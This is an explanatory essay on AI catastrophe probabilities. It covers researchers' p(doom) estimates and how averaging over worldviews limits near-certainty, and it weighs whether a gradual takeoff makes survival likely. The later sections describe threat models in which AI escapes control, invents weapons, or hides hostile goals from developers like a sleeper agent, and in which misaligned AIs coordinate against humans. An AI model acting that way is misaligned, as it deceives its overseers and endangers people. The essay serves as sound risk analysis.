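# Whether near-certain AI doom requires every credible worldview to predict catastrophe

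## What is near-certainty about AI catastrophe, and who holds it?

For about two decades, a small field of researchers has studied whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Most of them agree that the danger is real, but they disagree enormously about its size. Some put the chance of disaster at 2 or 3 percent, and many put it between 10 and 50 percent. A much smaller group, mostly at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, puts it above 90 or even 95 percent. The dispute is partly about how AI works and partly about how to assign probabilities when there are several accounts of how AI will develop and nobody knows which is right.

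Catastrophe, or doom, means human extinction or permanent human disempowerment caused by AI. Disempowerment means that people survive but no longer have any real say over what happens. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Alignment means giving an AI system the goals and values its makers intend. A worldview, or model, is a connected set of assumptions about how AI development goes, such as how fast systems improve and how hard alignment is. Each worldview yields its own probability of catastrophe.

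People can average over models the way an islander might combine two forecasts to judge whether tomorrow's ferry will sail. If a storm arrives overnight, as the first forecast predicts, the ferry has a 10 percent chance of sailing. If the storm passes to the north, as the second predicts, the chance is 90 percent. The islander thinks the first forecast is 70 percent likely to be right and the second 30 percent, so the overall chance of sailing is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.34. Most of that comes from the second forecast, even though the islander trusts it less. A model's weight is the probability a person gives to its being the right one, here 70 or 30 percent. In the AI debate, the survival chance is the probability within one model that humanity avoids catastrophe, which corresponds to the ferry's chance of sailing under one forecast. A benign model is one on which the survival chance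 is substantial, though survival is not guaranteed.

Near-certainty means a probability of catastrophe of about 95 percent or more, given that someone builds superintelligence with roughly present methods. Pessimists hold this view, while moderates take the risk seriously but put the probability well below that.

### The pessimists' thesis

The best-known statement of the pessimists' view is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. In a sentence quoted by Lawfare, they write that if a company or group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

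MIRI's *The Problem* gives the core argument. AI progress will not stop at the human level, because computers run far faster than brains and AI systems can help redesign themselves. A system able to finish long, difficult projects has to keep steering toward an outcome despite obstacles. This is all MIRI means by goal-oriented behaviour, which does not require human-like desires. Developers cannot choose where such a system steers, because current training methods work on observable behaviour and provide no way to instil a particular goal or check that the system has it. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like junk food. A superintelligence with unintended goals would treat people as obstacles and rivals for resources, and people would lose. Many of the relevant faults do not appear in weaker systems, so developers would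 have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt.

Near-certainty here concerns the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built by present methods. MIRI's researchers also write that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, and they want governments to halt development. A person can therefore be near-certain of catastrophe on that condition and still expect humanity to survive. Someone who gave 98 percent to catastrophe on that condition, and 60 percent to a ban that holds, would put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 39 percent (0.40 × 0.98), leaving aside other routes to disaster.

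MIRI's research leadership puts extinction at "upward of 90%" in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response. That figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence anyway, so their figure assuming somebody does is presumably the same or higher. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the book in 2025 and estimated MIRI's position at around 95 to 99 percent, remarking that its people are "kind of cagey" about their own number. Soares was more open that August, when *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news item relaying an interview in *The Times*, reported his estimate as "at least 95%" if current trends continue. When he spoke to Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* in September 2026, he stressed that he meant the death of literally everyone and called this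 "the most likely outcome", a weaker claim than "at least 95%".

### Estimates among people who take the risk seriously

In March 2023, Alexander listed estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2 percent, the philosopher Will MacAskill 3, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10 to 20, and the forecaster Eli Lifland 35. Holden Karnofsky gave 50 percent on a somewhat different question. Alexander put the average person working on alignment at about 30 percent and himself at about 33, and he thought Yudkowsky was above 90. As Alexander pointed out, the list makes Yudkowsky look more isolated than he was, because Alexander could not think of other well-known pessimists who had given a number.

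It is now a historical document, and the public figures of 2026 come with different time limits attached. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that he put human extinction by AI at "&gt;10% within the next decade", in a post that Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set beside this the 10 to 20 percent that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given for extinction, and the 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly". Lower figures are easy to find too, among them the 2.6 percent of the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, and the median of 10 percent in a December 2024 survey of researchers reported by Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

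Christiano's recent statements show how much the condition matters. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, and wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 percent if developers went at full speed without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Dividing 10 percent by one in three gives about a 30 percent chance of takeover given superintelligence. This estimate is crude and probably understates his view, since the 10 percent seems to allow for some slowing down and the one in three does not.

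At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI is built as quickly and easily as possible, according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. Axios quotes him on what follows if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." These statements are far closer to MIRI's thesis than "10 percent" suggests. Much of the gap between a moderate's headline number and a pessimist's can come from the moderate counting the chance that superintelligence arrives late or that people slow down first. The disagreement that matters for near-certainty is the gap that remains after allowing for this, which in Christiano's case is roughly the gap between one half and 95 percent.

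None of these figures is a measurement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast a policymaker meets, do not come from a validated model or method. They may well be right, and that is a reason not to make much of the difference between 15 percent and 25 percent. But even if 97 percent is a guess, anyone who states it is committed to a view about how much weight the hopeful accounts deserve, and other people can ask whether that view is defensible.

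### What the number counts

People in the field also use "p(doom)", the probability of doom, to refer to different events. Shendruk defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Axios uses "doom" for a range of disasters, from people turning powerful AI into a weapon to systems slipping beyond human control. In his Toronto talk, Christiano gave a probability of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI stops people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or have suffered collateral damage. That is twice his figure for a takeover in the same period, but the two don't conflict because they refer to different events.

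Alexander's own numbers show the effect most clearly, because he has published the parts. In 2025 he described himself as a "boring moderate with a sub-25% p(doom)". His 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, starts from what he calls the point of no return, after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives 20 percent to the first AIs past that point wanting to do so, at the current level of safety effort by companies. (If companies did only what ordinary corporate incentives encourage, he would say 50 percent.) If those first AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30 percent chance that human potential suffers some other permanent loss. Put together, the two give

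0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

So the same person can report 20 percent or 44 percent without changing his beliefs about AI. Neither figure is exactly the probability of catastrophe, defined as extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI. The 30 percent includes partly misaligned AI and AI that faithfully serves an abhorrent regime, which mostly fit that definition, but also a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence, which may not. His probability of catastrophe is therefore somewhere between 20 and 44 percent, far below 95 percent.

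His public estimate is still 20 percent, though he admits it is rough. He gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and notes that this should lower his estimate to perhaps 12 percent. He keeps it at 20 percent partly because a pause would mostly postpone the danger and partly, he concedes, because he may have grown attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

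Some people are close to certain of catastrophe under one definition but not another. An anonymous alignment researcher at a major AI company, interviewed in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, gave a 25 percent chance of extinction and an 85 percent chance of permanent disempowerment by 2100. The extinction estimate is similar to Alexander's, while the disempowerment estimate approaches MIRI's.

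Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone dies, which is a narrower claim than catastrophe and harder to defend. An argument that a superintelligence might keep some humans alive, out of indifference or curiosity or as part of a bargain, would count against the claim in their book's title. But it would not lower the probability of catastrophe if the survivors had no power over their future. To challenge near-certainty about catastrophe, a moderate needs models in which people survive and keep control of their future.

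### A claim about the world, or a degree of confidence?

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks much of this talk of percentages misses the point of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Bentham's Bulldog had called the two overconfident in a review. Harms replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that their thesis is a claim about the world, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. He says they are not arguing that readers should believe this with more than 90 percent probability, so criticizing their confidence is a criticism of them and doesn't address the thesis. He writes that their pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none, and that a short introductory book cannot convey that experience. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is probably making an error.

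Another reason he dislikes p(doom) is that a single number combines the chance that humanity stops in time with the chance that it survives if it does not stop. MIRI's people, in his words, predict "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". Yudkowsky has a similar complaint. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he would rather people say what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, because the answer shows how they think things work.

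Harms is right that a claim can be true even if the people who make it are too sure of it. Showing that the right probability was 60 percent would not show that the claim was false, and at 60 percent the case for stopping would still be very strong. He is also right to object to merged numbers, and that is why near-certainty has to be stated with its condition attached. But the question of confidence remains, because Yudkowsky and Soares write "will die", with no "probably", and Soares and MIRI's research leadership have put their own numbers on the outcome. If years of failed attempts at a solution justify those numbers, then the attempts are evidence, and outsiders can ask how strongly they count against each of the more hopeful accounts.

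### The moderate method and the pessimist reply

Moderates reason roughly as the islander does. They lay out several models of how AI development may go, give each a weight, and average the resulting probabilities of catastrophe. Some of these models end well because superintelligence arrives through many intermediate systems over years, alignment turns out easier than feared, or a visible failure frightens people into acting in time. The average is therefore well below 95 percent.

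Pessimists reply that an average across models is only as reliable as the weights assigned to them, and that none of the benign models deserves much weight. They think the core argument holds whether progress is fast or slow and however well-behaved today's systems look, so a list of hopeful scenarios gives no reason for optimism until someone shows that one of them is likely.

Does near-certainty require that every worldview with significant weight predict catastrophe? If so, have the pessimists given good enough reasons to put almost no weight on the worldviews that don't predict it?

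## How much weight on one benign model is enough to end near-certainty?

Near-certainty of AI doom does not require every worldview to predict catastrophe, because a person can be nearly certain and still give some weight to a model in which humanity survives. But that weight must be small, and a short calculation gives its limit.

Suppose the models exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them is right. By the law of total probability, the overall survival chance is then the sum, over all the models, of each model's weight times its survival chance. This is the islander's calculation with more forecasts. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and survival chances s₁, s₂ and so on,

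overall survival chance = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

All the weights, like the near-certainty itself, are conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Someone who puts catastrophe at 95 percent has 5 percent left for the whole sum. More generally, anyone who puts catastrophe at 1 − e or higher has to keep the sum at or below e.

The easiest case for the pessimist is one in which only one model gives any chance of survival. The sum then has a single term, w × s, so the weight w can be at most e/s. The table shows this maximum weight for three levels of confidence and three survival chances.

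| Probability of catastrophe | Benign model with s = 0.9 | Benign model with s = 0.5 | Benign model with s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 11.1 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| 95 percent | 5.6 percent | 10 percent | 25 percent |
| 99 percent | 1.1 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |

A pessimist who is 95 percent sure of catastrophe can therefore give up to about one-eighteenth of the weight to a model on which humanity very probably survives, or one-tenth to a model on which survival has an even chance. A quarter of the weight can go to a model with a survival chance of 0.2, but that model is hardly benign, since it makes catastrophe four times as likely as survival.

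Even these limits are generous, because they assume no chance of survival under any other model. If the pessimist's main model gives a small survival chance r, the limit on the benign model falls to (e − r)/(s − r). With r at 3 percent, someone who wants to stay 95 percent certain of doom can give the coin-flip model only 4.3 percent weight instead of 10. With r at 5 percent, they can give a benign model no weight.

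### Several modest hopes

Few people who reject near-certainty rely on a single benign model. Imagine someone who is three-quarters convinced by the pessimists and gives that 75 percent to a model with no survival chance whatever. She divides the remaining quarter among three benign models. A gradual takeoff gets 10 percent, with a survival chance of 0.4. Easier alignment gets 5 percent, with a survival chance of 0.8. Useful warning shots get 10 percent, with a survival chance of 0.3. Her overall survival chance is

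0.10 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.11,

which puts catastrophe at 89 percent. If she had believed in only one of the three and given the rest of her weight to the pessimists' model, she would have ended up at 96 or 97 percent. A pessimist therefore can't answer her by taking the benign models one at a time and showing that each is unlikely. She already thinks each of them is unlikely. The pessimist has to show that their combined contribution is under 5 percent.

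Some worldviews can disagree with a near-certain forecast of catastrophe, provided that together they carry very little weight or offer very little hope. If the overall probability of catastrophe is 95 percent, the models on which survival is at least as likely as catastrophe can have at most 10 percent of the weight between them, because any more would add over 5 percent to the overall probability of survival. At 99 percent, they can have at most 2 percent. All this assumes that the weighted arithmetic mean is the right way to combine models, and a different averaging rule can give a different answer.

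### What people's own numbers imply

Colbourn (April 2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum what they expected to happen in the cases where things go well. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a capable human mind can, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) Although the title addressed people with low estimates, one user who replied, Pivocajs, put the probability of doom at about 75 percent given AGI before 2035, and explained why it was not 99.9 percent.

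Pivocajs considered two models. In the first, a fast takeoff ends in an AI takeover. In the second, which Pivocajs calls a continuous multipolar takeoff, many powerful systems arrive gradually. They would be superintelligent by 2023 standards, but not necessarily by those of the civilization that exists when they arrive, which would have strong AI of its own. The usual arguments for a takeover assume an AI that far outmatches the civilization it faces. Pivocajs found both models plausible, saw no decisive evidence for either, and combined them by intuition into an 80 percent chance of doom this century. Pivocajs then lowered the figure to 75 percent, after an allowance of 5 to 10 percent for being wrong about the subject at a deeper level.

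Pivocajs gave no separate weights, but equal weights would fit the 80 percent if doom is certain after a fast takeoff and 60 percent likely after a continuous one (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8). Someone who kept the 60 percent but wanted to reach 95 percent overall would have to cut the weight of the continuous model from one half to one eighth, which is hard to justify without decisive evidence. They could instead argue that doom is much more than 60 percent likely under the continuous model. Pivocajs left that open too, remarking that a world can develop gradually for a while and then change suddenly, and that things can go "horribly wrong" even if no single AI ever takes control.

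The final allowance is for the catch-all, the possibility that none of the models anyone has spelled out is right. It is easy to leave out of the sum, but it can decide the result. If a person gives the catch-all 10 percent and puts the chance of survival under it at 50 percent, that alone adds up to a 5 percent chance of survival, which is all that near-certainty of doom allows. So a pessimist has to be very confident that the list of models is complete, or expect that an unforeseen future would usually be bad.

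David Johnston, another respondent, got his figure by multiplying three probabilities. He was at least 99 percent sure that developers would invest as much in controlling AI as recent experience seemed to warrant. He put 65 percent on no sudden change making that investment inadequate, and 70 percent on politics also going well enough. Together these give a 45 percent chance of a good outcome, and he thought harder worlds in which people invest more would add something to it. He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, but they illustrate a model with a weight of 65 percent and a survival chance of about 0.69. A pessimist who accepted the 0.69 could give that model a weight of at most about 7 percent. The two would then disagree about whether control methods fail suddenly as AI improves.

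Evan Murphy instead estimated the risk of "massively catastrophic misalignment" separately for two cases. He put it below 20 percent if one of the more cautious companies builds AGI first and then manages to stop others from building it. Otherwise he put it above 50 percent, and perhaps at 75 to 90. No weighting of the two cases could bring his overall estimate to 95 percent, because even the worse case leaves at least a 10 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A person can therefore fall short of near-certainty without giving any weight to a benign model, if their grim model itself leaves enough chance of avoiding disaster.

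### Counting the same hope twice

The woman with three benign models could add up their contributions only because her models excluded one another, but these models overlap as people usually describe them. AI progress can be gradual while alignment also turns out easier than feared, and warning shots could easily occur during a slow rise through many intermediate systems. Overlapping models can be handled by dividing the possibilities into cases that exclude one another, as the table does for two of the models, using made-up weights.

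| Case | Weight | Survival chance | Contribution to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff, easier alignment | 8 percent | 0.70 | 5.6 percent |
| Gradual takeoff, hard alignment | 22 percent | 0.10 | 2.2 percent |
| Sudden takeoff, easier alignment | 4 percent | 0.50 | 2.0 percent |
| Sudden takeoff, hard alignment | 66 percent | 0.01 | 0.7 percent |

The contributions add up to about 10.5 percent. Someone who treated gradual takeoff and easier alignment as two separate hopes would add 7.8 percent for the first, 7.6 percent for the second, and the last row, for a total of about 16 percent. That total is too high because it counts the 5.6 percent in the top row twice. Near-certainty fails either way in this example, but with smaller weights, the double counting could be the only reason it appears to fail.

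A writer called titotal replied to Colbourn with a list of eight ways to survive, which has this problem and another one. In four of the eight, nobody builds superintelligence: AI falls short of the hype, specialised systems turn out better than general ones, computing power runs out, or the world bans AGI after a few disasters. These may be good reasons to expect humanity to survive, but the near-certainty thesis is about what happens if somebody does build superintelligence. Colbourn made a similar objection, that his question had assumed AGI. The reply was that AGI might exist and still be too flawed to conquer humanity. That is a fair answer to Colbourn but not to the pessimists' thesis, because a system that flawed is not a superintelligence.

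The other four scenarios are that monitoring and enforcement make conquest too difficult, that well-behaved AIs defeat rogue ones, that developers have to solve alignment in order to get AGI at all, and that alignment is surprisingly easy. The last two are nearly the same, and either would make well-behaved AIs easier to build. titotal was "virtually certain" that at least one of the eight scenarios, or one not yet thought of, was likely. With the condition attached and the overlaps removed, the list supports perhaps two or three separate sources of hope, and its length adds nothing beyond those. They could still be enough, since putting 10 percent weight on one model with even odds of catastrophe already uses up all the doubt that near-certainty allows.

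### Models that are benign in name

A model can sound reassuring and still imply a low chance of survival. Suppose someone gives gradual takeoff a weight of 30 percent. If the chance of survival under gradual takeoff is 80 percent, it adds 24 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, which rules out near-certain doom. If that chance is 10 percent, it adds 3 points, and someone who sees no hope under any other model can still put the probability of doom at 97 percent.

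Matthew Barnett's hopeful and fatal versions of one model are very similar. In the future he considered most likely, AI improves without sudden jumps, governments regulate it before it becomes dangerous, companies spend billions on safety, and only slight misalignment remains. Competition then pushes people to automate nearly every job, including management, until AIs effectively control the world. Humans retire, mostly richer than before. Colbourn pointed out that a month earlier Barnett had published a typical story of AI doom that was very similar. In that story, AI also improves step by step, people retire and hand over control, and the AIs at first don't mind working for them. Then the AIs' values drift, and the AIs stop listening to people. Barnett called this somewhat likely but didn't put it above 50 percent, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the problem and ask it what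 to do.

Barnett put the chance of doom in the single digits when doom meant a sudden takeover followed by quick killing, and higher when it meant extinction or disempowerment more generally. The higher figure is closer to the one that matters here. Even his hopeful story may not count as avoiding doom in this broader sense. Another reader asked how long any group of humans could still change the direction of civilization if they wanted to. If the answer is "not for long", the story counts as a catastrophe. So does the outcome expected by a user called yefreitor, in which most people live through the arrival of AI, at least in the short run, but humanity permanently loses its chance to steer civilization.

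The survival chance also has to cover more than the first dangerous system. Prometheus, replying to titotal, asked what would stop someone from building a more capable AI after the first had turned out harmless. If humanity faced five such systems in turn and had a 90 percent chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. This assumes the risks are independent, but experience with the first systems might well make people safer with the later ones. Still, anyone who gives a 90 percent survival chance for a model should say whether it covers one system or all of them.

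### How to divide up the possibilities

Listing many ways to survive and only one way to die can make survival look likely. Yudkowsky warned about this in a prediction market he ran, where people bet on answers to the question *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* He wrote that people have a known bias toward assigning more probability to an outcome when someone breaks it up into many subcategories. A good outcome may sound "disjunctive", meaning that many separate routes lead to it, without being any more likely. One commenter there objected that the good outcome was even more disjunctive than Yudkowsky had made it sound, and that his arguments for doom would have just as little effect on what actually happens.

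The warning is sound, and it applies in both directions. Suppose the chance of survival is zero under one hopeless model and 50 percent under each of four benign models. If all five get equal weight, the overall chance of survival is 40 percent. If the hopeless model is then split into six versions that differ in how the AI comes to have the wrong goals, and all ten models get equal weight, the chance drops to 20 percent, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Weights have to come from evidence about how likely each model is, and splitting a model into versions should not change its total weight.

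The argument that the future is too hard to predict to justify putting the probability of doom above 80 percent runs into the same difficulty. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* replies that this gives no particular reason to stop at 80 percent rather than at 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The baseline risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero, so anyone at 30 percent already relies heavily on specific arguments about AI and would not need to trust them much more to reach 90 percent.

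Measured in odds, the step from a low baseline to 30 percent is indeed much larger than the step from 30 to 90 percent. If the baseline is 0.1 percent (a figure chosen for illustration), reaching 30 percent multiplies the odds of doom by about 430, and going from 30 to 90 percent multiplies them by another 21. Uncertainty by itself therefore does not single out a moderate number. But multiplying the odds by 21 still takes strong arguments, and going from 30 to 95 percent multiplies them by 44. A person who accepts the case for worry up to 30 percent still needs a reason to go further, and that reason has to remove nearly all the weight from the benign models.

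People also differ in how they divide up the outcomes. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* describes a deliberately simplified story in which everyone dies if alignment fails and something like utopia follows if it succeeds. It rejects this two-peaked picture and expects a future more like the present, a compromise among many parties, including humans. If people in such a future keep a real say over what happens, it counts as survival, however far it falls short of utopia.

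An outcome is "okay" in Yudkowsky's market only if it achieves at least 20 percent of the greatest value a good transition could have brought, and people now alive don't die or suffer some other awful fate. Humanity could avoid catastrophe and live in freedom and comfort, yet fail this test by making poor use of the cosmos, so someone who gives an okay outcome a 5 percent probability doesn't necessarily give catastrophe 95 percent.

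### The same limit for optimists

The same calculation constrains optimists just as tightly. If someone gives the pessimists' model a weight of 10 percent, and catastrophe is 98 percent likely on that model, the overall probability of catastrophe is at least 9.8 percent, even if the probability is zero on every other model. Scott Alexander's 2023 list of estimates in Astral Codex Ten puts Aaronson at 2 percent, which is possible only if the pessimists' model gets a weight of no more than about 2 percent. The list also puts the median machine learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace at 5 to 10 percent, which limits the weight on the pessimists' model to about the same range. These limits are somewhat too low if the estimates include the possibility that superintelligence never arrives.

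Harms uses this kind of argument against Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate of 2.6 percent leaves the pessimists' model a weight of less than 3 percent. According to *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the blogger acknowledges that the future is hard to predict and that this counts against extreme confidence in either direction, yet he is more confident of a good outcome than the average expert, and far more confident than several people he respects. If humility about rival worldviews is a reason to doubt an estimate of 97 percent, it is also a reason to doubt one of 3 percent, so a moderate who relies on it has to accept a substantial probability of catastrophe.

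A pessimist whose estimated probability of doom falls from 98 to 85 percent has little reason to change their position on policy, but an optimist whose estimate rises from 2 to 12 percent may have to change theirs completely.

### Difficulty as a continuous range

Dividing the possibilities into separate models of easy and hard alignment is a simplification, because researchers often treat difficulty as a matter of degree. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a scale from simple cases of wrong goals to systems that deceive their developers, with alignment becoming harder to verify along the scale. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses a five-step scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, on which one step is the difficulty of the Apollo programme, and argues that uncertainty about where alignment falls on this scale explains much of the disagreement among experts.

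Christiano described a simple version of this idea in a reply to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", a 2022 post that urged people to value each improvement in humanity's odds even if survival seemed out of reach. To solve alignment, he supposed, the quality of humanity's research has to exceed some threshold. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will turn out to be, so its quality has a probability distribution, and further work moves the centre of that distribution upward. If the distribution is logistic, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, then

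log odds of survival = (expected quality − threshold) / spread.

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. Each unit of progress adds the same amount to the log odds wherever the threshold lies. Christiano imagined a major breakthrough that cut his estimate of doom from 20 percent to 10 and might move Yudkowsky's from 99 percent to 98. Both changes roughly double the odds of survival, though the first is much larger in percentage points. The two could therefore agree about the value of the breakthrough and disagree only about how far away the threshold was. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky has since insisted that his post was about fighting for changes in log odds and never tried to give an absolute number.

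Near-certainty depends on the absolute probability of catastrophe, which on this model depends on how far the threshold is from the expected quality, relative to the spread. For a 95 percent probability, the threshold must be about 2.9 spreads above the expected quality, and for 99 percent, about 4.6 spreads.

The threshold is also uncertain, which widens the total spread. Suppose someone's central guess is that alignment needs 100 times as much effort as humanity will manage, a shortfall of two factors of ten, and that their uncertainty about this shortfall follows a normal curve. With a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the chance of survival is about 2 percent, so the person is near-certain of doom. With the same central guess but a standard deviation of two factors of ten, it is about 16 percent. To stay at least 95 percent confident of doom, the person needs a standard deviation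 of no more than about 1.2 factors of ten. A pessimist who thinks in terms of a continuous range therefore has to justify a narrow curve rather than dismiss a benign model.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* concludes that the work will "very likely not" be done in time, given when its author expects superintelligence to arrive. That puts most of the curve beyond the effort available, but near-certainty requires at least 95% of the curve to lie beyond it.

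## Does a gradual takeoff make survival likely?

In a gradual takeoff, AI rises from roughly human level to superintelligence through many intermediate systems, over years rather than days. Capable AIs would then exist for some time before any AI could defeat humanity. People find hope in this mainly because those AIs could do much of the work on alignment, allowing far more effort than humans could put in alone.

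Alexander made this argument in his 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten. He granted the pessimists that an AI can pursue a single inhuman goal, that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely, and that a clever enough AI could escape any confinement and invent a weapon that kills everyone. He called an AI that could do this a world-killer. It would have to be extraordinarily clever, because it would be inventing its weapon alone and in secret while people tried to detect it and shut it off. Einstein and von Neumann were not that clever, so if AI improves step by step, systems as clever as the greatest human scientists will arrive before any world-killer. Alexander imagined genius-level AI in the 2030s and world-killers in the 2040s.

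He saw several ways people might get useful work out of the intermediate systems. The systems might answer questions without having goals of their own. Their goals might match human ones in situations resembling their training, and people could use them only in those situations. Or they might have bad goals but be so much weaker than humanity that people could coerce or bargain with them.

Millions of such systems could then do centuries' worth of research on alignment. Engineers could also learn from each generation's failures, so that methods developed for one generation at least roughly worked for the next. And the systems could block particular means of attack, for example by working on vaccines if some of them noticed a way to turn a virus into a superpathogen, before any AI was both able and willing to use it. These helpers would have plenty of computing power, all the relevant data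 and the cooperation of human researchers, while a world-killing AI would have to work in hiding. For Alexander, the question was whether an AI that can destroy humanity under hostile conditions arrives before or after AIs that can work out, under ideal conditions, how to stop it. He thought the AIs that can stop it would arrive first.

### What the argument depends on

Survival requires enough time between the first useful AIs and the first lethal one, and that depends on which weapons an AI could invent as well as on how fast AI improves. An AI that killed everyone with a pandemic or a nuclear war would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations. It would have to wait until robots ran industry, or invent something like nanotechnology, tiny self-replicating machines that could kill people and build whatever the AI needed. Yudkowsky thinks an AI only slightly smarter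 than the smartest humans might be able to invent them, while some scientists think such machines are physically impossible. If they are easy to invent, there will be little time even if AI improves gradually.

The intermediate AIs also must not be secretly hostile. Alexander's example is an AI that is trained to make cake but comes to want a strange crystal of sugar and fat, which satisfies its actual goal slightly better. If it is clever, it knows that people would retrain it if it started making crystals, so it keeps making cake and waits. Alexander compares it to a sleeper agent. If many of the intermediate systems are like this, their help is worse than useless, because they propose alignment methods that are convincing but wrong. Engineers find faults only in the AIs that are too stupid to hide them.

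Alexander thought the danger depended on when AIs become coherent, that is, when they start consistently pursuing one goal. He expected people to die if this happens at around the level of a human with an IQ of 150, but to muddle through if it happens at something like 1,000. He also doubted that hostile AIs would all join forces. An AI that wants sugar crystals might get a better deal from humans than from another AI that wants protein crystals, and millions of AIs planning a revolt would have to communicate a great deal, which people might notice. Yudkowsky worried that superintelligences could make binding commitments to one another without communicating openly, and that humans could not take part. Alexander answered that AIs able to do good alignment research would probably come before such superintelligences.

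Hostile AIs could still be useful if people could check their results. It took Newton to invent calculus, but many people can confirm that it works. Alexander hoped that at least some alignment research could be checked in the same way. For example, if an AI proposed a way of reading other AIs' internal workings, people could try it on many test systems. A pessimistic friend replied that using a theory is easier than spotting where it fails. Newton's theory of gravity also looked correct, and it took Einstein to see that it was subtly wrong.

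### How fast AI is improving

Two common measures of AI progress are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score, and the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the index but warns that both measures have flaws. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and only one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

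In its early stages, a gradual takeoff would look like a climb through many small steps. But nobody knows how many points separate today's systems from superintelligence, or whether the steps will stay small. Time horizons are also hard to measure, because the tasks must be long enough for the best AIs to fail at many of them, and timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive. Neither point scores nor time horizons show whether an AI is honest.

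More recent evidence suggests that AI progress is speeding up. In November 2026 METR published an eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, based on confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself and found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next year, but it judged that AI could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

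Outsiders cannot check much of this. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the 80 percent. But if the estimate of the pace is even roughly right and applies to the whole field, it matters for Alexander's argument. A gap that would have lasted ten years at the old pace would last a little over five at 1.9 times that pace, and less if the acceleration continues.

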